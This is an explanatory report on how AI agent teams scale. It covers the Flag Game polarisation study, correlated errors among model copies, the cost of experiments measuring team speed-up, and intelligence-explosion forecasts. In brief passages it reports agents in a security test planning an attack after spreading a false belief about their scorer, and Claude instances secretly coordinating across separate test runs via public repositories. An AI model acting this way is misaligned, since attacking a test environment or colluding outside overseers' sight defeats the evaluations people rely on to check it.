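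Those 44 agent-minutes were only about 0.5% of the colony's time, and what happened in the rest is more informative. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that 22 characters died in the first 20 minutes. They lost only their equipment, but the agents became timid. An agent called Ada told the others to wait in lit shelters until they got a short assignment. She had become the leader because her name was at the top of the directory, so 46 of the other 49 agents wrote to her first. Some agents asked for permission before removing grass. One asked eleven colleagues for string to make a fishing rod, and eventually got it by killing a spider.

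The agents sent about 5,900 messages, or one per agent every minute and a half. The Navier–Stokes agents sent one every 8 to 20 minutes.

Another Minecraft run suggests explanations other than team size. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes four agents that had to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. Nobody assigned them roles. They died 605 times but won after about 27 hours, having sent 229 messages, or about one per agent every half hour. There were far fewer of them than in the colony, and they ran on a different model. They also had a definite goal, whereas a colony told to build a thriving civilisation can easily mistake a new rule for progress.

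The researchers ran the colony only once, with one model, so the evidence is anecdotal, as Berliner Zeitung points out. It shows that a capable model can waste a team's time in this way, but not how often this happens. Cursor reduced similar timidity by making a planner responsible for each part of the work. The colony's software is public, so somebody could try the same fix there.

### How extra evidence can split a team

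Agents can also put their effort into persuading one another of different answers. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) of NTT Research and Harvard University designed an artificial task to study this. Each agent sees a different random piece of a hidden flag, about a sixteenth of its area, and the team has to name the country from a list of 28. In the main version, the researchers repeatedly pick two agents at random, and one tells the other which country it suspects, with a one-sentence reason. An agent can remember at most eight messages.

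Pavlova and Tanaka count a team as having reached consensus if at least 85% of its agents name the same country, right or wrong. They count it as polarised if at least two countries each have the support of at least 25% of its agents.

The researchers ran teams of 4 to 128 agents on the older model GPT-4o, about 40 times for each size. On average, the share of agents that named the right country was highest in teams of 16. *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw's article from NTT Research, reports that the share levelled off at 32 and then declined. The table shows how the runs ended, with ranges that come from raising and lowering the two thresholds.

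| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

Small teams often agreed on the wrong country. Large teams almost never did, but more than half of the largest ones split.

The flag of Yemen shows why. It has red, white and black stripes, while Austria's has only red and white. An agent that sees some black can rule out Austria's flag, but one that sees only red and white may insist that the flag is Austria's. Other agents see too little to decide and mostly follow what they hear.

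Suppose 15% of the possible pieces settle the question correctly and 2% point firmly to the wrong country. In a team of 4, there is a 52% chance that no agent holds a decisive correct piece, in which case the team may agree on a guess. In a team of 16, that chance is only 7%. But the chance that at least one agent holds a misleading piece rises from 8% in a team of 4 to 28% in a team of 16 and 92% in a team of 128. Once a team has agents of both kinds, neither kind changes its answer, and the undecided agents keep hearing both.

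This explains the splits better than it explains the fall in accuracy. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, average accuracy doesn't peak at any team size if the shares of correct and misleading evidence stay fixed. They got a peak, at 32 agents, only when they averaged over the shares measured in the actual runs. With 40 runs per team size, the drop in correct consensus from about half the runs to about 40% could also be due to chance. The shift from agreement on a wrong answer to polarisation is much clearer.

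Simple changes helped small teams a lot. When eight agents could all see one another's answers, telling them to take those answers more seriously raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. But when agents talked in pairs, the strongest version of this instruction did worse than a milder one, because agents relied too much on wrong answers from other agents. Eight agents under a manager reached 57% accuracy if the manager ran on GPT-5.4, but only about 48% if it ran on GPT-4o.

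Pavlova and Tanaka tried these changes only on teams of 8 or 16, so nobody knows whether the changes would prevent splits among 128 agents. One discouraging result is that giving one agent in eight a much more informative piece of the flag raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points in teams of 8 but only 17 in teams of 128.

A harness could avoid the argument by combining the pieces, since 128 random pieces would usually cover nearly the entire flag. Evidence in real projects seldom fits together so easily. Before the Hugging Face attack, a few agents had read a paper about their security test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. Pavlova and Tanaka note that the scorer did no such thing, but no agent could inspect it to check, and the belief spread on the message board and helped motivate the attack.

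Splits can also be useful, because some agents in a polarised team still hold the correct answer and can object to the wrong one. Nobody is left to object once the whole team has agreed on a wrong answer.

### Why 10,000 copies can be worth ten

Agents that never exchange a message can still make the same mistakes, because copies of a model have had the same training. If ten people measure a table with rulers from the same faulty batch, averaging their results reduces the error from unsteady hands but not the error from the rulers.

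To see how much this matters, suppose that N agents each estimate a number. Their errors have variance σ², and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average estimate contains one term for each agent and one for each ordered pair:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

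The average of M independent estimates has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judgments the N agents are worth:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Statisticians have long used this formula for surveys that question several people from the same place, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from AI models. As N grows, M approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ.

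| Correlation ρ | 10 agents are worth | 2,000 agents are worth | 10,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 667 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 95 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

If the correlation between agents is 0.1, a team of 2,000 and a team of 10,000 are both equivalent to about ten independent agents. Even at 0.01, going from 2,000 to 10,000 agents adds the equivalent of only about four independent ones.

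Measured correlations are often much higher than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. At that average, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more similar models could not raise the number above 1.3. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, so by the same formula 10,000 people would be equivalent to somewhere between three and ten independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

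Tests of judgment give similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models sorting software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. That calculation seems to use the models' answers rather than their errors, so it may count agreement on correct answers as a lack of independence. All of these results come from groups of different models, and copies of a single model probably share even more errors.

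The formula describes the precision of an average, and a majority vote can do much better. Suppose each of 10,000 agents is right 60% of the time and ρ is 0.1. Bertalanič and Fortuna approximate such a group as about ten independent voters, whose majority is right 74% of the time. But *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the same correlation can arise in another way. If all the agents copy one answer on a random 10% of questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right 96% of the time. The number of effective voters therefore doesn't determine how accurate a vote will be. Under either assumption, though, 10,000 agents don't do noticeably better than 2,000.

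Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another. If 30% of agents find the right answer and no more than 10% choose any one wrong answer, the right answer wins. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), this can happen in open-ended reasoning, where there are many ways to go wrong. Agents that exchange reasons can also check one another's steps. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the reasoning instead of counting votes.

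Solving an open mathematical problem is more like a search than a vote, and in a search even a tiny correlation between attempts can remove most of the benefit of adding more. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 1 time in 5,000, going from 2,000 attempts to 10,000 raises the chance of at least one success from 33% to 86%. If instead there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability the problem requires, in which case each attempt succeeds 1 time in 500, and otherwise every attempt fails, the average chance per attempt is still 1 in 5,000 and the correlation between attempts is less than 0.002. But 2,000 attempts now have a 9.8% chance of at least one success, and the additional 8,000 raise it only to 10%.

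Developers can lower the correlation by making agents less alike. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) predicts that varied prompts, more randomness in the model's answers, different memories, and rules that encourage disagreement would all help. But in the second search example, varied prompts would help only if they led the model to ideas it would otherwise never try. Varied prompts are most useful when the model could find the right approach but usually starts with another.

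Mixing models can help too. In the Flag Game, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 beat teams running on either model alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Using models from several companies should therefore reduce the correlation somewhat, but the benefit may shrink as the models improve. Better training could teach agents to communicate and still increase the loss from shared errors.

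Cursor tries to vary what its reviewers see as well as which model they run on. In its SQLite project, some reviewing agents read a worker's full transcript, others saw only the result, and others only the code. Lin suspects these overlapping reviews did much to keep the quality up, though he gives no measurements. A mechanical check such as Lean catches shared errors more reliably because it rejects an invalid step no matter how many agents accept it, but it can't help if all 10,000 agents overlook the same idea.

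## Why has nobody measured it, and what would a measurement take?

The obvious test is to give the same hard problem to 2,000 agents and to 10,000, and see how much sooner the larger team finishes. At public prices, one pair of runs on a problem like Navier–Stokes would cost about $10 million, and luck could easily decide which team finished first. Smaller tasks would make a proper test affordable, but few existing tasks are long enough to keep thousands of agents busy.

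### The price of one comparison

At the public prices that Willison used, the Navier–Stokes run would cost $6.5 million, not counting the text the agents read. The price of a 2,000-agent run depends on how long it would take, which is what the test should find out. For planning, assume that λ is 0.6, the middle of the range that Understanding AI quotes from Toby Ord. Then

Time for 2,000 agents = 88 hours × 5^0.6 ≈ 231 hours

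If every agent writes at the same speed in both teams, the smaller team works 462,000 agent-hours and the larger team 880,000. The smaller team's run costs about $3.4 million, and the two runs together cost $9.9 million. The total would be $9.4 million with λ at 0.5 and $10.5 million with λ at 0.7, so a wrong guess about λ hardly affects the budget.

I doubt that this price alone explains why OpenAI hasn't run the smaller team.

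In the same effort, OpenAI used 170 billion tokens on other problems, enough for two runs with 2,000 agents. But a company with that much spare computing will usually try to prove a new theorem rather than prove an old one again.

### How many pairs would be enough?

Comparing one run by a large team with one run by a small team would show very little about which is faster on average. Suppose times to solution follow an exponential distribution, as they do when a run that hasn't yet succeeded is equally likely to succeed in each hour. If 10,000 agents need 88 hours on average and 2,000 need 231, the smaller team will still finish first in 28% of such comparisons.

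Each pair gives an estimate of λ:

λ = [ln(time of 2,000 agents) − ln(time of 10,000 agents)] / ln 5

Let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time. Assume that s is the same for both team sizes and that the runs don't influence one another. The difference between the two logarithms then has a variance of 2s², and averaging over n pairs divides this by n:

Standard error of λ = √(2s²/n) / ln 5

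Reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires an n of about 77 × s². For exponential times, s is π/√6, or about 1.28. The table also covers the case where the smaller team has 100 agents instead of 2,000.

| Assumed spread of times | Pairs of 2,000 and 10,000 | Cost | Pairs of 100 and 10,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1.28 (exponential) | 127 | $1.3 billion | 16 | $120 million |
| s = 0.6 | 28 | $280 million | 4 | $30 million |
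| s = 0.3 | 7 | $70 million | 1 | $7.5 million |

Even with a standard error of 0.1, the estimate wouldn't be very precise. If it were 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.4 to 0.8, which corresponds to a marginal speed-up of between 1.9 and 3.6.

Nobody knows which row fits Navier–Stokes. If s is 0.3 and a typical run takes 88 hours, about two-thirds of runs take between 65 and 119 hours. If run times are exponential and average 88 hours, one run in ten finishes within about 9 hours and one in ten takes more than 200. The exponential case is plausible if the solution depends on a single insight. If it takes about a dozen steps of similar length, fast and slow steps partly cancel out, and s falls to roughly 0.3 even if the time for each step is exponential.

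Wang and colleagues' results with teams of ten suggest that the spread depends heavily on the task. The standard deviation of the teams' scores was 1% of the average on a structural design task and 68% on filling in missing Lean proofs, the highest of all 12 tasks. These are scores rather than times, but the result is discouraging for anyone planning to repeat a mathematical search.

Better statistics would help a little. A researcher who knew that the times were exponential could compare average times instead of average logarithms and would need only about 77 pairs, or $765 million. Comparing 100 agents with 10,000 would save far more, because a bigger difference in size makes the effect of λ easier to distinguish from noise. But it would give only an average λ between 100 and 10,000, so it wouldn't show whether most of the gain came before the team reached 2,000. The 100 agents would also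 need 58 days.

### Finding a task that lasts

Navier–Stokes would be a poor test problem even if the runs were free. The proof is public, so newer models can learn it in training and agents with web access can look it up. OpenAI could avoid this by rerunning the September model with the stored copy of the internet that its agents used. It should then exclude the original run from the results, because that run became famous for succeeding, so it was probably luckier than average.

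Unsolved problems have no known answers that could leak. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of real unsolved research problems in mathematics. But nobody can say in advance whether one of them will take a day or a century to solve, and a published solution spoils the problem as a test for later models.

Tasks with known solutions are mostly too short to test teamwork among 10,000 agents. The tasks behind METR's original estimates of what AI can do mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent needs two hours and λ is 0.6, a team of 10,000 should finish in 29 seconds. Some tasks also have a maximum score that much smaller teams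 can reach. When Wang and colleagues had two teams of 50 label the points of a network, both reached it.

Rebuilding large programs is a more promising task. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an AI must recreate a whole program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to software for cryptography and bioinformatics, and some are private, which makes leaks less likely. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI runs each of 30 tasks three times.

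According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, a run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, while software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Suppose a single agent can finish a task in 19 days for $2,600, and λ is 0.6 at every team size.

| Agents | Time to solution | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 days | $2,600 |
| 100 | 29 hours | $16,400 |
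| 2,000 | 4.8 hours | $54,400 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 hours | $103,500 |

A pair of runs with 2,000 and 10,000 agents would then cost $158,000 instead of $9.9 million. Seven pairs would cost $1.1 million and 127 pairs about $20 million, which is cheap by the standards of AI companies.

The main weakness of this test is that the work would last only 1.8 hours. At one message every 20 minutes, each of the 10,000 agents would send about five messages, and the program may not have 10,000 parts worth giving to separate agents. A task ten times as long would allow 18 hours, but seven pairs would cost $11 million. Software may also be a poor guide to other work. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post about the shortage of long tasks, METR says MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of the tasks in its existing suite than it had hoped.

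Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents a well-defined but open-ended research problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, train more efficiently. He would measure how much progress each population made in a fixed period.

He warns that such a test has to distinguish between the losses caused by working in parallel and the growing difficulty of the problem. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much work as the one before: 1 unit, then 2, then 4. An agent that does 7 units of work makes three improvements. Nine agents that divide the work perfectly do 63 units in the same time and make six. Counting improvements would suggest that nine agents are only twice as good as one, although they lost nothing to coordination. Timing how long each takes to make three improvements avoids this mistake, because both must do the same 7 units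 of work, and the nine agents finish in a ninth of the time.

Researchers can also record partial progress in software, for example by checking every hour what share of hidden tests the program passes. One run then gives times for many milestones. These times are not independent, so ten milestones from one run provide less information than ten runs.

### Which opponents does the team need?

Besides teams of different sizes, the test needs one agent working for a long time and a team whose members never communicate. The single agent is impractical for Navier–Stokes because, with λ at 0.6, it would need about two and a half years, and its model would be long out of date by then. On the 19-day task, the single agent is the cheapest run.

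Measuring the silent team takes fewer runs than it seems to, because a researcher can use the same runs many times. Suppose five separate agents solve a problem after 20, 40, 50, 70 and 90 hours, an average of 54. If the researcher takes the faster agent's time from every possible pair, the average for a silent team of two is 37 hours. A silent team of five takes 20 hours, the time of its fastest agent. Wang and colleagues used this method for scores. Similarly, a run with 10,000 silent agents contains five separate runs with 2,000. The researcher has to check that the agents are silent, because Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories.

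Everything else should stay the same. Park and colleagues come close to this with small teams, whose agents share the same model, tools and instructions. The agents claim approaches by racing to create numbered folders, so no two can claim the same one. OpenAI, by contrast, changed the model, the prompts and the number of agents during the Navier–Stokes run.

But using the same harness for every team size isn't necessarily fair. A shared log that works for five agents would give each of 10,000 too many messages to read, while a hierarchy built for 10,000 would add needless overhead for five. Instructions also affect the comparison. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, teams led single agents by more when both received detailed guidance than when both received little. A reasonable compromise is to give every team size the same budget for tuning on practice tasks,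 then freeze all the harnesses before the real test. The single agent should be tuned the same way, given how much Kimi K2.5 gained on its own from managing its context better.

Equal token budgets cause a similar difficulty. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports the researchers' view that splitting a budget among agents can leave each one too little to use complicated tools. The comparison therefore needs to be run at several budget sizes.

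Clock time also depends on more than how well the agents coordinate. METR doesn't report how long agents take, because the time varies greatly with the set-up and the company running the model. Ten thousand agents could slow down the servers they share, and a researcher might mistake the delay for poor coordination. It would help to run the team sizes in random order on reserved machines, and to record the length of the longest chain of steps as well as the hours.

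A measurement also needs a rule for when to stop the clock. In a race to a proof, the clock should stop at the first solution that passes the check. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination (2026)* tests groups of up to eight agents, and most of its systems stop only when every agent has stopped. That makes sense when the agents' answers have to be combined, but in a race the measured time would depend on the slowest of 10,000 agents.

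### Runs that never finish

Budgets are limited, so every run needs a time limit, and some runs will reach it without a solution. Leaving those runs out of the average time would make small teams look much better than they are, because small teams fail to finish more often.

Suppose a team of 10,000 agents and a team of 2,000 each get five runs of up to 200 hours. The larger team finishes all five, in 90 hours on average. The smaller team finishes two, after 120 and 160 hours, and runs out of time in the other three. Dropping the failures gives the smaller team an average of 140 hours, so the marginal speed-up is 1.6 and λ is 0.27.

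Statisticians call the three unfinished runs *censored*. Their true times are at least 200 hours, but nobody knows how much longer. If times are exponential, the best estimate of the average counts all the hours:

Average time = total hours of all runs / number of solutions

For the 2,000 agents this is (120 + 160 + 600) / 2, or 440 hours. The marginal speed-up is now 4.9 and λ is 0.99. The same ten runs therefore show either heavy losses or almost none, depending on how the researcher treats three failures.

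If the smaller team never succeeds, the data give only a lower limit on its average time. Five failures add up to 1,000 hours without a solution, which rules out, with 95% confidence, an average time below about 330 hours. They can't show that 2,000 agents would never succeed. If the times aren't exponential, for instance because no team can finish in the first 100 hours, the researcher needs a different formula from the one above. This is another reason to begin with small tasks, where enough runs finish to show the distribution of times.

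### Ten thousand people for two weeks

Paying 10,000 people $50 an hour for 88 hours of work each would cost $44 million, excluding recruiting and training. (If the 88 hours are clock time, each person works about 29 of them and the total is $14.7 million.) Adding a run with 2,000 people, again with λ at 0.6, would bring the cost to $67 million for the pair of runs, and seven pairs would cost $470 million.

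Finding the people would be harder than finding the money. A developer can reset agents and give them the same problem again, but people remember it, so seven pairs on one problem would need 84,000 different people. There are surely not that many specialists in fluid equations. The organisers would also have to stop participants from using AI, or decide how much to allow.

People also need a reason to try hard. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a 2015 match in which four top poker professionals played for $120,000 in prize money against a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The program lost the match, which lasted 80,000 hands because luck decides so much in any single hand.

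Experiments with much smaller groups could still answer a useful part of the question. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)* had people and agents attempt tasks from the same suite of 170. A researcher could extend this to teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 people and teams of agents of the same sizes, then compare λ for people and agents.

Suppose a programming task takes one person ten weeks, or $20,000 at $50 an hour. With λ at 0.6, one run at each of the four sizes would cost about $221,000. If s is 0.3, one such set gives a standard error of about 0.1. But people differ more in skill than copies of a model do, so s could easily be 1. The researcher would then need about ten sets, costing $2.2 million, for the same precision. That is less than a quarter of the price of one Navier–Stokes pair. The experiment couldn't establish how 10,000 people would perform, but it would replace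 estimates of λ that now range from 0.1 to 1.3.

Past projects are free to consult, but they are a biased basis for comparison. People write histories of the projects that succeeded, seldom record the hours, and choose the size of a team to suit the job. Asking experts to estimate the human time isn't much better. Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved a MirrorCode task in 14 hours for $251, and that METR and Epoch AI believe a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At $50 an hour and 40 hours a week, the agent was between 16 and 135 times cheaper. The range is this wide because the estimate of human time varies by a factor of more than eight, even though the agent's cost is known to the dollar.

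### Who could run the test, and would they publish it?

Academic researchers mostly work with tiny teams of agents. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* tests no more than eight agents and leaves out models with more than about 70 billion parameters because of the cost.

Grants are too small for a test on the scale of Navier–Stokes. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents, which the company and several partners announced that June. The entire fund would pay for one pair of runs at that scale. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the largest single grant is $1 million, which would nearly cover seven pairs on the 19-day task.

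Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, fits the question fairly well. It calls for reproducible test environments with a realistic number of agents, and for ways to predict how a population's abilities change with its size. But it focuses mainly on agents that belong to different owners, whereas the Navier–Stokes agents all worked for one owner.

It also suggests using smaller models as stand-ins for the most capable ones, which could save a lot of money. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ten agents running on a model with 27 billion parameters cost about as much as one or two running on GPT-5.6 Sol. It is doubtful that the results would carry over, because OpenAI had to train its models to cope with messages from other agents, and a smaller model without this training might have a much lower λ. A few runs with both kinds of model at 10 and 100 agents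 would show whether their curves have the same shape.

Bertalanič and Fortuna propose a cheaper pilot. They complain that papers disagree about whether ten agents help and have no common scale for comparing results. Their method runs a small team and estimates two numbers, one of which indicates whether more agents would keep adding independent evidence or soon add little. A developer could use it to rule out hopeless designs before paying for a large run. It can't replace the large run because it doesn't measure time.

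AI companies have the computing power, but they have published little. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote in August 2026 that current evaluations don't measure what groups of agents can do, and that system cards contained almost nothing about this beyond some basic tests of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's tests of up to 100 agents followed four weeks later.

Companies also choose which results to announce, which can badly distort a measurement. If completion times are exponentially distributed and a company publishes only the fastest of five runs, the published time will average a fifth of the true mean. Dividing work perfectly among 10,000 agents instead of 2,000 would give the same fivefold speedup. The remedy, which medical researchers already use for drug trials, is to register the tasks, team sizes, number of runs and time limit in advance, and publish every run, including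 the failures. An outside evaluator with access to the logs could confirm that no runs are missing.

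## What do forecasts of AI-driven research assume?

Some researchers expect AI to improve faster and faster once it can do the work of AI researchers, because each better model would help build the next. Their forecasts start from millions of automated researchers and need a value of λ to convert that number into a pace of research. A hundred times as many researchers could make research 10 times as fast or more than 600 times as fast, depending on the λ a forecaster picks.

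### Papers that pay for more researchers

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model in which a company has a fixed number of chips, enough to run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers, which write two papers a month.

Improvements also get harder to find. If the next doubling of efficiency takes three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. Progress in this model speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

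The threshold is two because Eth and Davidson assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers (λ = 1). The table uses their faster example, in which each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and varies only λ.

| λ | Papers from twice as many researchers | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |
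| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 2 months | 1.8 months | 1.7 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2 months | 2.1 months | 2.3 months |

With λ at 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the model reaches infinite progress after 8 months. With λ at 0.7 that takes 26 months, and with λ at 0.5 it never happens. Ord's range for teams of agents, 0.5 to 0.7, therefore includes both runaway progress and a slowdown. Eth and Davidson chose the numbers of papers only as an illustration, so the table shows how much the result depends on λ but can't be used to predict what will happen.

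The forecast itself is based on r, the number of times software has historically doubled for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, and according to the forecast it probably is.

### What the figure of 2.6 includes

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loop. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

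They first count the researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model writes about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives 20 million automated researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. They also assume that AIs as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's. (By their conversion, the Navier–Stokes run was worth about 1,000 years of one researcher's work, compared with Patel's 4,000.)

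They then use the formula that Jones introduced for a whole country's research, with software in place of technology:

Growth rate of software quality = constant × E^λ / A^β

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of effective research labour, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. If E doubles while A stays the same, software improves about 2.6 times as fast (2^1.40), the figure Naam quotes from their work.

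That 2.6 doesn't measure what happens when a company doubles its agents. E counts an AI that does the work of two researchers as two, so it mixes ability with headcount. The λ comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which studied three areas of AI research and used the number of published papers as a proxy for the amount of research. Companies were also buying far more computing power in those years. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the progress attributed to better software in such estimates may have depended on bigger computers. Their own equation leaves out limits on computing and data.

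A λ above 1 also means that researchers gain more from working alongside one another than they lose by duplicating work. Earlier estimates of λ for people range from about 0.1 to 1.3, so 1.4 is a very optimistic choice for agents that share one set of chips.

The differences between these values grow quickly as the number of researchers increases. Chan and colleagues think that after full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would make the automated workforce a hundred times larger within months or years.

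| λ | Pace with twice as many researchers | Pace with 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, low end of Ord's range | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| 0.7, high end of Ord's range | 1.6 times | 25 times |
| 1, Eth and Davidson's toy model | 2 times | 100 times |
| 1.4, Chan and colleagues | 2.6 times | 631 times |

After one doubling, 1.6 is only 15% more than 1.4. After a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings, the larger result is 2.5 times the smaller.

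### How good do agents have to be compared with people?

In Chan's equation, progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β. A λ of 0.6 for agents would therefore rule out an explosion if β is 1.01, but not if β is below 0.6. Both parameters are estimated from the same historical data, which constrain their ratio, about 1.39 here, much more tightly than either value. If λ was 0.6 for the human researchers of the past, β must have been about 0.43, and agents with a λ of 0.6 would still make progress speed up.

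Progress would speed up more slowly, though. Chan and colleagues calculate that its pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.43, the same calculation gives about three years.

The forecast depends on how agents compare with people. Ideas presumably get harder to find at the same rate whoever is looking for them, so a forecaster can estimate β from human history and combine it with λ for agents. With a ratio of 1.39, progress speeds up as long as λ for agents is more than 72% of λ for people.

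| λ for human researchers | Implied β | Agents with λ = 0.5 | Agents with λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | progress speeds up | progress speeds up |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | progress slows down | progress speeds up |
| 1.4 | 1.01 | progress slows down | progress slows down |

Oddly, the worse people are at working in parallel, the more likely agents are to cause explosive progress. If human researchers made today's progress while duplicating much of each other's work, the difficulty of finding new ideas can't be rising very quickly.

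The 72% is very uncertain. Across the three areas of research, the lowest bound of the 90% intervals for the ratio is 0.38 and the highest is 3.2. A ratio below 1 would mean that agents need a higher λ than people to keep progress from slowing down.

### Naam's case that more agents mostly buy speed

Naam thinks these forecasts assume far too much, because he finds that extra agents mostly increase speed and bring only logarithmic gains, or less, on harder problems.

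Logarithmic gains would be too weak to sustain an explosion. In the toy model, suppose each doubling of the number of researchers adds one paper a month, so that 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 researchers write 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 papers a month. Each doubling of efficiency still takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first five doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.7 and 2 months, and each later one takes longer than the one before.

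Naam's conclusion follows if the gains are logarithmic, but his evidence for that is thin, as he partly admits. He extrapolates to a billion agents from teams of at most 100, and many of the tests had a maximum score, which limits the gains they could show.

Test scores are also hard to use because the forecasts measure software in doublings, and nobody knows how many points one doubling is worth. If every doubling of software quality added 10 points, a score that rose logarithmically with team size would mean that software quality followed a power law, so the logarithmic score would be no cause for pessimism.

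He also cites OpenAI's figures on its own research. Token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%, which implies a power-law exponent of about 0.1. These figures may understate the benefit of the extra tokens, because the number of experiments depends on how many chips are free to run them. The tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments, which a count of experiments doesn't measure.

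Naam's best argument is about breakthroughs. He expects that self-improvement will need new concepts to continue, and that parallel agents are much better at searching through variations than at finding new concepts. If no agent running on today's models can think of the necessary idea, even a billion of them won't find it. Chan and colleagues also note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. But if so, they argue, making each AI more capable would expand effective research labour by more than their model assumes, and progress could speed up more. Both views can be right, since Naam is talking about adding copies of a model and Chan and colleagues are talking about improving it.

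### Two replies

λ may also be higher for AI research than Ord's range suggests. Understanding AI points out that AI research is the kind of long, checkable work on which teams have helped most. Brown makes a related point in 许's account of his interview with Patel. Problems in machine learning come with numbers to improve, so they suit AI better than deciding which branch of mathematics to explore.

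Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in how well researchers work in parallel, partly because new agents don't need years of training. But there would still be a limit on how many researchers can be useful at once. Better tools raise that limit, and building them is itself research. If the limit rises as fast as the number of researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly, an intelligence explosion comes later, and if it rises much more slowly, research becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating. Nobody has estimated how fast the limit rises, though Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* at least treats the losses from parallel work as a separate parameter.

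The other reply is that speed can turn into ability, because a team that finishes its experiments sooner gets a better model sooner. Eth and Davidson's loop depends only on the number of papers produced per month. Naam concedes that agents work faster, which supports much of their argument, though how much depends on whether experiments can keep up with the agents.

### Waiting for experiments

According to 许, Brown says that thinking is almost the only limit on progress in mathematics, whereas machine learning also needs experiments, many of which have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

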